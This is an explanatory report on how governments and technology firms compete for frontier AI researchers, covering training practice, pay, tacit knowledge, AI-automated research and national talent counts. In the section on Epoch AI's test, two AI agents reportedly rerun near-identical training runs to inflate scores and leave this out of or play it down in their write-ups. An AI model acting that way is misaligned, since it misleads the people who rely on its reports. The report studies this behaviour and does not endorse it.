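# Competition between governments and technology firms for frontier AI researchers

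## What frontier AI researchers do and who employs them

Few people know how to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Organisations that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Most of these researchers work for a few firms in the United States and China, and employers elsewhere can rarely match the pay. Technology firms compete to hire them, and several governments have begun to compete too, spending public money to recruit researchers, keep them at home or bring them back from abroad.

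Many government plans use the phrase "AI talent", which is too broad to identify frontier researchers. It can mean an office worker who is good at using a chatbot or the person who chooses the training data for a new model.

### How a team makes a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each next token. The program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The later stages, called post-training, turn the model into a useful assistant or an agent that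 carries out tasks.

Frontier labs publish little about how they do this. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training time for some of their largest systems. The K2 Team (2026), at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, gave an unusually full account in *K2-Horizon*, which documents six models from the first data to the final tests. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, is behind the frontier, trailing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on most of the tests that the team reports. The stages of the work are the same as at the frontier labs, though those labs surely have methods that outsiders don't know about.

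An important early decision is what mixture of data to train a model on. The K2 Team had three candidates, one heavy on web text, one on mathematics and one on instructions paired with answers. It lacked the resources to try all three at full size, so it trained small models on each. At the largest trial size, 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture did best, with an average score of 40.5 on 13 tests, compared with 36.6 for the web-heavy one.

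The team then fitted curves to show how the loss fell as models and datasets grew, extended them to a model of 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, and converted the predicted losses into predicted test scores. This reversed the order of the mixtures, with the web-heavy one now first at 57.4 and the instruction-heavy one last at 55.1. The team chose the web-heavy mixture, relying on curves extended to about 20 times the size of the largest small model and 340 times the largest amount of data used to train the small models. It did not train the rejected mixtures at full size, so its choice, though well reasoned, is untested.

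Designing the model takes the same sort of judgement. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, recommends starting from a design that already works and changing it only where a test shows that the change helps. Intuition is unreliable here. For example, adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they seem like ideal material.

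Test results can also be ambiguous. The K2 Team tried halving the batch, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. In small models of three sizes, the loss on the training text fell by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text held back for checking, the loss fell by 1.1 per cent at one size and 0.4 per cent at another, and rose slightly at the third. The team judged this evidence good enough to halve the batch for its largest model, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens.

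Once the full run starts, the work turns to monitoring and repair. The loss can jump without warning and ruin the model, so the program saves a copy every 250 steps, and an automatic monitor restarts the run from a recent copy when the loss becomes abnormal. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, this was often not enough, and the run had to go back further 40 times. In one episode, close to step 199,555, the loss rose about twentyfold, from 0.9 to 18. Restarts from step 199,500 mostly failed at nearly the same place. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the problem reappeared about a thousand steps later. The monitor then restarted from a single copy more than forty times, and the problem ended only when the run went back further again. The team deliberately set no limit on these repeats, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that an engineer needs to choose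 how far back to go.

Post-training begins with a model that is good at continuing text. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on worked examples of good answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted to favour what scored well. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Arcee, describes using automatic checks where an answer has a clear right form, and a second model trained to grade answers where it has none. Because Arcee had spent most of its machine time on pre-training, it kept post-training short and released the model as a preview.

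Much of the work now goes into building environments where models can practise tasks. The K2 Team set up isolated computers, a search engine and simulated users, and trained separate versions of its largest model for five kinds of work, including search, office tasks and scientific reasoning. It then merged the five versions into one model and used worked examples to fix the weaknesses it found in testing. Arcee had done the reverse, training on worked examples first and using reinforcement learning afterwards.

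Interpreting test results is a separate skill. The reinforcement-learning score of the office-work version rose from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent, but about half of that gain came from the model no longer sending malformed requests to its tools, which had been penalised. The model was solving more tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the rise in score. In another case, the team had put every practice coding project in a folder with the same name. The model learned to expect that folder, and its pass rate dropped by 40 per cent when the tests put projects elsewhere. The team fixed this by varying the folder names in the training data, which was simple once someone had worked out the cause.

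### Frontier researchers and the wider AI workforce

A frontier researcher is someone who makes the technical decisions in pre-training or post-training a frontier model. They decide what data goes in, which small experiments to trust, when to abandon a stretch of training, what to reward, and whether a better score reflects a better model. Job titles do little to identify them, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for many kinds of technical work.

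Most people who work with AI are not frontier researchers. A software engineer may build a customer-service tool on top of a finished model, a data scientist may forecast sales with standard statistics, and a lawyer may have a chatbot draft a contract. None of them helps develop frontier models. The engineers who write the training software and keep thousands of chips running together are a less clear case. A full-size training run is impossible without them, and it makes sense to count them as frontier researchers where they decide how the run proceeds.

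The research institute interface, based in Berlin, has tried to sort the workforce by depth of technical involvement. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) set out three levels, and a data brief a year later, Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), applied them to newer workforce data, from September 2025:

| Tier | Who is in it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI-literate staff | People in non-technical jobs in the AI industry, or with an interest in AI but a job in another field | Using AI tools, spotting uses for them |
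| 1, software and data professionals | Developers and data scientists who may use basic machine learning | Programming, databases, simple predictive models |
| 2, AI researchers and engineers | People who develop, apply or study deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models | Image recognition, generative models, neural-network design |

The 2026 brief covers about 1.6 million people across all three tiers and leaves out China's domestic workforce because the data are too thin. Germany has more than 17,000 people in tier 2 and over 75,000 in tier 1. Tier 2 includes anyone whose job is to apply deep learning, such as an engineer who adapts an existing model to find scratches on car doors, so Germany's tier 2 figure is not a count of people who have steered the training of a frontier model.

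The classification is also rough. Interface used a language model to classify people from their online professional profiles, and the model agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test cases. The institute reasonably considers the totals more reliable than the individual labels, but tier 1 is so much larger than tier 2 that modest errors can distort the tier 2 total. If 5 per cent of Germany's tier 1 belonged in tier 2, the top tier would grow by almost 4,000 people.

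Hugging Face estimates that, with enough machines, two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and a few more could handle post-training and other specialities. The frontier has moved a long way since Llama 3, and the labs' teams are larger than that, but the group that makes the central decisions is still tiny compared with any national count of AI workers. Policies aimed at AI talent in general may therefore benefit a country without bringing it any frontier researchers.

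### Who employs them

American and Chinese companies are the main employers of frontier AI researchers. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, picked for technical advance, historical importance or citations, and Stanford HAI counted 95 of them for 2025. Companies made 87, companies and universities together five, universities alone one, and other bodies two. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, the Chinese firm Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Stanford HAI's chapter lists 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, where LG's research arm made four, and one each from France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong. Its web summary lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding to its list, but the order is the same. Model counts are only an indirect measure of how many researchers work in each place, since one team can release several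 models. Universities and state bodies employ fewer researchers, and the Abu Dhabi institute behind *K2-Horizon* is one of the few public employers that train large models from scratch.

Companies have only recently overtaken universities in producing leading AI models. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition system by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won a leading contest by a wide margin and set off the present era of deep learning. Google bought the researchers' small company the following year in an early acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Universities still produced most of the leading models at that time, according to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which covers 173 notable language and vision models. In 2022 company teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and university teams produced two.

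Researchers moved to industry along with model development. According to *The Future of Computing Research* (2016), by the middle of the 2010s twice as many new computing PhDs were joining companies as taking academic posts, and companies had begun to recruit professors and sometimes whole research groups. Publication records in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) show more and more researchers leaving universities, mainly for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. On average, researchers in industry published less than academics but received twice the citations. This fits the paper's suggestion that companies may have hired the strongest researchers, though a company's computing power and colleagues may also make a researcher's work more widely cited.

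Money explains much of the shift. University researchers seldom have the funds to buy or rent enough chips, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that running a large cluster takes expertise in distributed computing. PhD students have little chance to learn this because they mostly work alone or in small teams. The same paper finds that the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels, as language models do) from an academic-led team used less than 1 per cent as much compute, meaning chips and machine time, as the largest industrial one. Chinese research organisations trained a notable share of the large models from outside industry, so the divide may be narrower there. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes how companies now also have a heavy presence at the main scientific conferences. A university or ministry that wants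 someone with experience of a full-size training run will therefore usually have to recruit from a company and compete with its pay.

### What a pay package contains

Reported offers to a few researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Such figures are easy to misread because a pay package usually combines a fixed yearly salary, bonuses for signing or for annual performance, and company shares or a promise of shares. For senior people, the shares are often by far the largest part. Employees receive them in portions over several years, commonly four, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early normally gives up the portions that have not yet vested.

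A hypothetical offer might include an annual salary of $500,000, a signing bonus of $1 million and $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. A newspaper might report it as $11 million (the four-year total), $3.5 million (the first year's pay) or $2.75 million (the yearly average), and all three would be correct. Someone who left after eighteen months would have earned about $4.75 million, or less if the contract required them to return part of the signing bonus.

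The value of the shares also changes. Reports normally use the price on the day of the offer, so the $8 million in shares becomes $16 million if the price doubles before they vest, or $4 million if it halves. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to value because their price comes from the latest round of investment, and staff may have to wait for a stock-market listing or a company-arranged sale to turn them into cash. Some grants also depend on performance targets, in which case the reported figure is the most the person could receive.

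## Why so few people can train frontier models

The usual explanation for the shortage of frontier researchers is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. On this account, researchers learn it on very large training runs, which only organisations with enormous amounts of compute can make, and those organisations publish little of what they learn. The number of experienced people therefore grows slowly whatever employers pay, and higher offers mostly move people between labs. Each part of this argument has some truth, though some parts are weaker than they sound.

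### What large runs teach

People learn to handle some problems only by training at scale, such as the jump in loss that kept returning in the largest *K2-Horizon* run. Restarting from a much earlier copy of the model worked better than restarting from a recent one, which suggests that the damage began well before the loss jumped. Faults such as a broken chip, a bad stretch of data or too large an adjustment to the parameters can cause such a jump, and they need different remedies. With a small model, nobody has to work out which fault is responsible, because restarting from scratch takes little time or computing power.

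At full scale, mistakes and delays waste a lot of computing time. A 10,000-chip cluster that sits idle for a day loses 240,000 chip-hours. OpenRSI, a project that turns openly published training recipes into tests for AI agents, puts one pre-training exercise on models of up to 2.5 billion parameters at 18,432 chip-hours, about a thirteenth of what the idle cluster loses.

Small experiments are also an unreliable guide to what works in a large model. In the K2 Team's trials, the data mixture that worked best for small models came last when the team projected the results to a bigger one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and the company is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would carry over to real training. People who have seen such predictions succeed or fail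 at full size have an advantage that is hard to get any other way.

The K2 Team did write its episode down, though, so anyone can now read that the latest saved copy may already be spoiled. Much of this knowledge is therefore not strictly tacit. It is harder to write down how to judge a failure that nobody has described yet. Some of the know-how also belongs to teams, so one experienced hire cannot supply all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a process in which people design an improvement, build tests for it, write the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the successful ideas into a main run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

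### Compute, secrecy and published recipes

Few organisations can pay for the compute needed to train a frontier model. Running 20,000 chips for a month, which is modest by frontier standards, takes 14.4 million chip-hours, nearly 800 times as many as one of OpenRSI's pre-training exercises. Some lesser-known labs, including the K2 Team and Arcee, have also trained large models.

Outsiders can practise post-training much more easily than pre-training. OpenRSI's post-training exercise uses a model with 122 billion parameters and takes 20,864 chip-hours, only slightly more than the pre-training exercise on models a fiftieth of the size. Outsiders can practise post-training at a realistic size because someone else has already paid to pre-train the model and released it, but they can practise pre-training only on much smaller models.

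Labs keep a great deal secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports the claim that labs publish little, but it counts against the claim that the knowledge is tacit, because Anthropic would have no reason to redact passages that could not help a competitor who read them.

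The effect of hiring depends on whether people who can train frontier models are scarce mainly because of secrecy or skill. Employees who change jobs can take secrets with them immediately, as far as the law allows, and rivals may also discover those secrets independently. Skills take time to acquire even when nothing is secret. If secrecy explains more of the scarcity, one well-informed recruit could help a new team a great deal, but the advantage might wear off quickly.

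Outsiders can read a growing number of accounts of how models are trained. Besides those from Abu Dhabi, Arcee and Hugging Face, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has described its main models in a series of papers. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, explains a method from Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, for training a small model with feedback from a stronger one, and includes the loss function and an outline of the code. Such accounts can save a new team months of mistakes, but they tend to leave out failed experiments, and the researchers have usually moved on by the time they publish. *K2-Horizon* is a fair test of what a team can do with open knowledge and generous funding, and the result was still behind the frontier.

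### How many people have the skill

Press accounts in 2026 put the number of people who can train frontier models very low. In the Euronews article *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, Mealha estimates that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier systems at scale, but gives no method. Author lists on model reports measure different things, though they seem to offer firmer numbers.

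The best breakdown of such lists is in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It counted 197 authors on the company's report on its V3 model. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation (labelling examples for training) and 17 in business and compliance, while two belonged to more than one group. The report on R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, listed 194 people and marked 18 of them as core contributors. DeepSeek's conventions for crediting people also changed from paper to paper. Its first report credited 86 authors and named 53 other contributors separately, 40 of whom became authors on later papers.

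| Group | Number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mealha's estimate | A few hundred | People at all firms who can build frontier systems, by an unstated method |
| Core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 | 18 | People whom the company singled out as central |
| Authors of all five DeepSeek papers to February 2025 | 31 | Staff who stayed involved from model to model |
| Research and engineering authors of V3 | 148 | Technical staff, whether or not they made the main decisions |
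| Authors of the system card for OpenAI's o1 | 265 | People credited on a document about one model and its safety tests |

A rough calculation reconciles the press figure with the longer lists. If a dozen organisations work at or near the frontier and each has a team the size of DeepSeek's, together they would have 216 core contributors (18 each) and almost 1,800 technical staff (148 each). Both totals may be too low, because the biggest American labs probably have larger teams. "A few hundred" is therefore a believable count of the people who make the central decisions, but many more have useful experience of a large run.

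No count includes people who could do the work if given the chance. Epoch AI has divided frontier AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to running experiments and reporting the findings, and no one is likely to be expert in all of them. The skill belongs partly to teams, as it does in building an airliner, so it is hard to say how many individuals can train a frontier model.

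### DeepSeek's home-grown team

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the scarcity argument to explain. The company was founded in 2023, and within two years it had a model that competed with the best American ones. If only a few established labs had the know-how, DeepSeek should have had to hire from them.

Zegart and Johnston studied the 223 people credited on the company's five papers from January 2024 to February 2025. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49, about a quarter, had been affiliated with an American institution at some time, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

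In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty authors had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

In the 2025 study, 15 authors appeared to hold current American posts, at places that included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. These are unlikely employers for people who build language models in China, and the catalogue has probably merged people who share a name. Such errors would add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share trained only in China may be higher than the study found. The catalogue also relies on publications, so it can easily miss a job at a company where someone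 published nothing.

The 31 people who appear on all seven papers look less home-grown than the rest, as only ten of them are in the group with purely Chinese careers. Most of the others presumably spent time abroad, unless the catalogue has confused them with other people. But time at a foreign university would have taught them little about pre-training a frontier model, because universities rarely do it.

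Those 31 people are also evidence about how quickly experience accumulates. According to the update, their number held steady while the wider pool grew by 133. The group could not have grown, because anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five. Apparently nobody in the original group dropped out, so DeepSeek kept its most experienced people through at least five published models and probably learned a good deal from each. The wider pool grew fairly quickly, by more than half in about a year, although that count includes people who label data or handle compliance.

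DeepSeek therefore shows that a new team does not have to recruit from an existing frontier lab. But it still had to learn by training a succession of large models, and it needed the compute to do so. The company's well-known figure of about $6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. A country with capable graduates, a great deal of compute and a few years might train its own frontier researchers. Higher salaries alone would not be enough, because graduates become experienced researchers by working on large training runs.

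### Whether AI can do the research itself

All of this assumes that training models will continue to require people. The labs are trying to automate the work, and Epoch AI tested how far they have got. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a post-training method. The experiment measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

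Sol found a small improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. However, its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent in a comparison at similar running times that counted only the part that followed the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out, so a person would have had to check everything.

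Epoch AI also ran the test on newer models whose training data had probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the tacit-knowledge argument, because the models had the written method and still could not reproduce its full benefit. However, the test covered only AI agents, and a good human engineer might have done better with the same paper.

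The test also sets a high bar because it compares the models with SDPO, a human idea that worked, and not with human ideas that failed. It is hard to say how far behind the models are without knowing how many human teams would match SDPO in 3,000 chip-hours.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) gave 13 models 45 tasks in AI development and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model closed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent. That does not mean it is 29.7 per cent as good as a researcher, because the best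 possible score may be perfection, which no human would reach either. The results on pre-training tasks are more informative, with no model averaging more than 6.2 per cent.

Post-training, where success is easier to check, looks closer to automation. In PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can post-train other models, the leading score rose from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent in roughly six months, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* reports that an AI system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model without human help, and that the model came eighth of about 4,000 in a reasoning contest run by NVIDIA. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained OpenAI's smaller Luna model by itself, from a fairly vague instruction.

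### What the labs say about their own speed

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every day of human work. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up a model. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in more than half the time.

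Running time is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. METR tried to measure progress more directly in an 11-week study of Anthropic, which included internal data and interviews with about 15 employees and is summarised in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

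Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in public. Its August report described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under double, with the possibility that the true figure was higher. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, partly because AI was doing a growing share of the work of developing its successors.

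### Replacement, or a higher premium on the best

If the trend continues, AI could end the scarcity by replacing the researchers. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 a system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself when asked, entirely on its own. The Decoder cites a claim by Anthropic that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. A model's skills, unlike a person's, can be copied at little cost, so employers would no longer need to outbid one another for a few hundred people and would compete for chips instead. Countries without a frontier lab might gain little, because the labs could keep their best research models for themselves.

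AI could also make the best researchers more valuable, at least for a time. Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding, running experiments and fixing bugs, and 20 days of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the project takes 28 days instead of 100, with 20 of them spent on judgement. The same researcher can then finish more than three projects in the time one used to take. As a result, a lab gains more from good judgement and wastes more compute when a researcher lacks it. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

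There are hints of this inside OpenAI, where the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agent time a day and those at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) interprets the gap as a sign that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. But spending doesn't measure results, and the heaviest users may be wasteful.

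The two outcomes could happen one after the other. In the example, the researcher's value rises as long as the 20 days of judgement still need a person, and falls sharply if agents take those over. Anthropic's single-digit figure does not show which stage the company has reached, because the few decisions left to people may be the ones that matter most. The weak results on pre-training and open-ended research suggest that, as of December 2026, judgement still needs people.

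Beginners may feel the effects of AI agents sooner. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them because agents do so much of the troubleshooting. The agents make each researcher faster, and one that explains a failure may also teach well. But people have learned the trade partly by debugging, so a lab that hands debugging to agents could train fewer of the experts it still needs.

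Employers have to hire researchers without knowing when AI might be able to do their work. Someone who joins a lab in December 2026 with shares vesting over the usual four years would receive the last of them in late 2030, more than two years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

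## Where the researchers are, by country and by firm

No public register lists frontier researchers, so people estimate where they work by counting a larger group that they hope is similar. Some count researchers with papers at a leading scientific conference, while others use the online job profiles of people who work with AI or track AI workers' moves between companies. The results differ even on whether the United States or China comes first, mainly because each method covers different people.

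### Authors at a leading conference

The longest-running count uses authors at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, sampled the conference's authors in 2019 and 2022 and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, repeats the exercise for 2025 and covers just over 10,000 of that year's 25,677 authors. All three counts treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin.

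The 2019 figures in the table below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 2022 figures come from that paper, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* and Carnegie's look back at 2022. Where a cell has two numbers, the sources differ.

| Share of NeurIPS authors (per cent) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
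|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 46 or 47 | 57 |
| First degree in the United States | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Working in China | 11 | 27 or 28 | 41 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 or 46 | 34 |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | 37 | 57 | 69 |

The figures for 2022 differ by up to four points, so small changes in this series mean little. The Economist counted the 2025 authors separately and found that half had started out in China and that about 37 per cent of top researchers now work there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Both shares are lower than Carnegie's. These differences are much too small to explain the change since 2019.

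More authors now work in China than in the United States, almost entirely because China kept its own graduates. Of the 57 per cent of authors who trained in China, 69 per cent stayed. They make up 39 per cent of all authors, and everyone working in China makes up 41 per cent. American graduates who stayed at home make up less than 12 per cent of all authors, about a third of those who work in the United States. The other two thirds took their first degrees abroad, many of them in China. Asia Business Daily reports that in 2022 Chinese graduates already outnumbered American graduates among the top researchers at US institutions, by 38 per cent to 37. Carnegie found that the Chinese share had risen by another four points by 2025.

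The Carnegie Endowment also gives a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures are close to the difference between the number of researchers who work in each country and the number who trained there, so they cover moves made over whole careers, not a single year. A professor who left Shanghai for Boston in 1998 counts as much as a student who left in 2025. Carnegie also reports 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. This comparison is even less reliable, because the smaller 2022 sample probably contained only a few American-trained researchers in China, and one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably.

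National shares also don't show growth in the number of researchers. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors rose in proportion, the number working in the United States grew by about 60 per cent even as the American share fell, and the number in China more than tripled. Acceptance is also less of a distinction than it was. Carnegie calls the authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but there are more than 25,000 of them, too many for the comparison to fit well.

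A bigger problem is that frontier labs publish little, and a researcher who stops writing papers on joining one drops out of the count. Carnegie's 2025 ranking of institutions has Peking University first, Tsinghua University second and KAIST, a South Korean university, third, all ahead of Google, which came first in 2022. Yet companies make nearly all the notable models. The ranking leans towards academic research, where many authors are still students. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that authors write their own histories.

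Lists of the people who built particular models would be a better guide, but little of that evidence exists. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The same article mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. The first figure is well under half the Chinese share among conference authors in the United States and the second is somewhat above it, so the conference is a poor guide to any single employer.

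### Who stays and who moves

Comparing two conference samples cannot show whether individual researchers moved, so Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in the 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors, and many had moved from universities to companies since 2019.

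The ten researchers who left the United States included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. At least eight of the others founded companies, took leading roles at technology giants or became professors at leading universities. Losing a tenth of the group can therefore matter more than the proportion suggests, though the United States has clearly kept most of the group.

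According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. These figures imply a fall of only about 45 per cent before the last year. Much of the decline therefore depends on the figure for the latest year, which is often the least complete in data of this kind. Stanford HAI still puts more AI talent in the United States than in any other country.

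The conference counts may lag behind such a change. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports experts' warning that the effects of recent American visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not show yet, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study or work years earlier. Mobility was already falling before those measures. MacroPolo (2020) found that 53 per cent of top researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, and its later edition put the share at 42 per cent in 2022.

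Online job profiles can show a move within months, and they include people who never publish. The 1.6 million profiles that Interface analysed suggest that more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in the period it has studied. This finding shows only the direction of the net flow, not its size. Interface also does not say how many of the people moving belong to its top tier of AI researchers and engineers, so the change could be due to moves by other workers, such as data analysts.

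Interface's reversal also falls in years when the data are weaker. Its profiles come from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from public sources. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same supplier to study moves between companies, but stops at 2022 because the record of job changes gets worse after that year. The reversal may well be real, since American visa costs rose and European recruitment grew over the same period, but for now it is an early signal.

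A similar doubt applies to the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce in the United States, which fell from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent between April 2024 and September 2025, by Interface's count. Interface takes this as a sign that people are going home. For departures alone to explain the fall, about 30 per cent of the Chinese-trained group would have had to leave in 17 months. Faster growth in other groups is a likelier cause, since the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6 to 19.0 per cent over the same period. Carnegie's conference data show the opposite trends among top researchers. The Chinese share of those in the United States rose, while the share of top Indian researchers who work there fell.

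### Why India's large workforce does not imply frontier researchers

Interface finds more people in its two lower tiers, AI-literate staff and software and data professionals, in India than in any other country, and puts India's share of the global AI workforce at over 16 per cent. The United States leads in the top tier and overall. Interface leaves out China, which would surely rank high. The data company Digital Science, cited by 凤凰网, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

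Interface counts more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru alone, over twice as many as in any American city. This is hard to reconcile with the 16 per cent figure, which would leave only about 50,000 for the rest of India, including Hyderabad, Delhi and Pune, so at least one of the figures must be rough. India's AI workforce is very large either way. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India also produces more AI-relevant bachelor's graduates than the United States.

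India's position is much weaker among top researchers. Its share of NeurIPS authors fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution made Carnegie's ranking in either year. The kind of work available explains much of the gap. Bengaluru has more than 880 centres where multinational companies run software and other services for their operations elsewhere, and foreign employers value the staff partly because their salaries are low. Interface puts the median software salary at about $12,000 a year in India and $131,450 in the United States. Engineers who maintain a bank's software or adapt finished models make none of the decisions that frontier researchers make.

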